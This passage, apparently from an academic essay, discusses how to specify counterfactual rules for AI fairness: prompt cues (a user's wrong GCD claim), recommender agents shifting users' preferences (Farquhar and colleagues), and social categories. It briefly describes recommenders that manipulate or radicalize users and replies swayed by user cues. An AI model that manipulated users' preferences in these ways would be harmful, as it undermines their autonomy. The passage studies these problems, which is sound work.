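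The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the environment is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides. They also point out that this fails if the content that interests a user most happens to radicalize them, because a recommender would show it even with no incentive to radicalize anyone. One example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but how to prove stability remains an open problem.

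### A sentence, a taste and a category

Two of the objections to counterfactuals about race were about coherence. One was that the supposed change makes no sense, and the other was that it could refer to several different changes. Rules about cues in a prompt usually avoid both problems. If a rule specifies which sentence to delete, everyone who applies it to the same prompt will make the same edit. The wording "however someone phrases the question" is less specific because it covers countless edits, but an auditor can interpret it to mean that none of them should affect the output, and can test as many as time allows.

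Even so, some cues are part of the request. In an example from Africa and Mani, a user says that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 and asks whether this is right. Deleting the user's answer would leave "this" with nothing to refer to, so the version without the cue has to be a different request, to calculate the number. The correct reply to the original is "No, it is 7", and the correct reply to the other version is "7". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a larger version of this problem for sex and race, but here it is easy to solve, because the rule can require both replies to give the same number without requiring them to be identical.

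A change in a user's preferences also makes sense, since preferences change all the time. But to specify a single change, the designer has to choose a default and decide which of the user's attitudes count as preferences. In the simulation, interest in a topic was delicate but loyalty to the service was not. Yet loyalty looks like a preference too, and a user may be loyal to a service because of an interest in its topics. Farquhar and colleagues accept that dividing the real world into variables for a causal diagram is difficult, and that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

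| Forbidden influence | Does the change make sense? | Does the rule specify a single change? |
|---|---|---|
| A cue in a prompt | Yes, unless the request depends on the cue | Yes, if it gives the exact edit |
| An agent's effect on a user's preferences | Yes, if we can separate them from the user's other attitudes | Only after someone chooses a default |
| A person's social category | Critics and defenders disagree | Only after someone says what changes with it, and when |

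Counterfactuals about preferences are in one respect easier to specify than counterfactuals about social categories, because the change begins when the agent acts and the user's earlier history stays the same. To work out what a reader's tastes would have been if a recommender had shown a different article on Monday, a designer needs a good model of how articles affect readers, but doesn't have to imagine the reader with a different childhood.
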